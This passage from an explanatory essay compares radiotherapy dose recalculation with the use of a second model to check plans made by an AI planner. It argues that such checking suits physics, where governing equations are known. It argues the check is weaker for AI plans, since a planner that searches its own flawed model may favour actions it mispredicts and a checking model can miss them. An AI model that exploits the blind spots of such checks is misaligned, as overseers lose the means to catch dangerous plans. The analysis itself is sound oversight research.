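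Recalculation takes less work than measurement, so hospitals can also use it to decide which plans to measure. *Treatment plan prescreening for patient-specific quality assurance measurements* examines this use. In another study reviewed by Barnes, fewer than 25% of plans needed a measurement after recalculation. This saves work on faults that both methods can detect, but a good recalculation result provides no evidence about the treatment machine.

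Some hospitals now adjust the plan while the patient is on the treatment couch, to allow for changes in the body since the original scan. Staff then have no time to deliver the new plan to a phantom and take measurements first, and *Automatic, machine-agnostic, convolution-based beam, and fluence modeling* gives this as one reason recalculation is becoming more important.

### Differences from checking an AI planner

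Radiotherapy is unusually well suited to checking with a second model, because physicists know the equations that govern how radiation passes through matter. Two programs that solve these equations in different ways should reach nearly the same answer, so a disagreement of a few per cent is informative. No such equations exist for how warehouse workers or customers will behave. Two good models of people could often disagree about a safe plan, and a tolerance loose enough to prevent constant false alarms might miss many dangerous plans.

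A hospital also treats the same parts of the body with the same machines year after year, so it can set its tolerances from hundreds of earlier plans. An AI planner may propose something nobody has tried, and a checking model's record on ordinary plans would then be a poor guide to its accuracy on the new plan.

The hospitals' planning systems in the audits had searched their own models, as AI planners do, so unlike the programs that researchers tested on random inputs, they could have favoured beams whose effects they predicted wrongly. Kry and colleagues' results are better evidence than Wegener and colleagues' for a planner that searches its own faulty model, because Wegener and colleagues added their errors to finished plans.

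When two programs disagree, physicists can also measure the true dose, at least in a phantom, and use the result to correct whichever program is wrong. Engineers could settle some disagreements about a warehouse route with a trial run, but not those about a plan whose effects take a year to appear.
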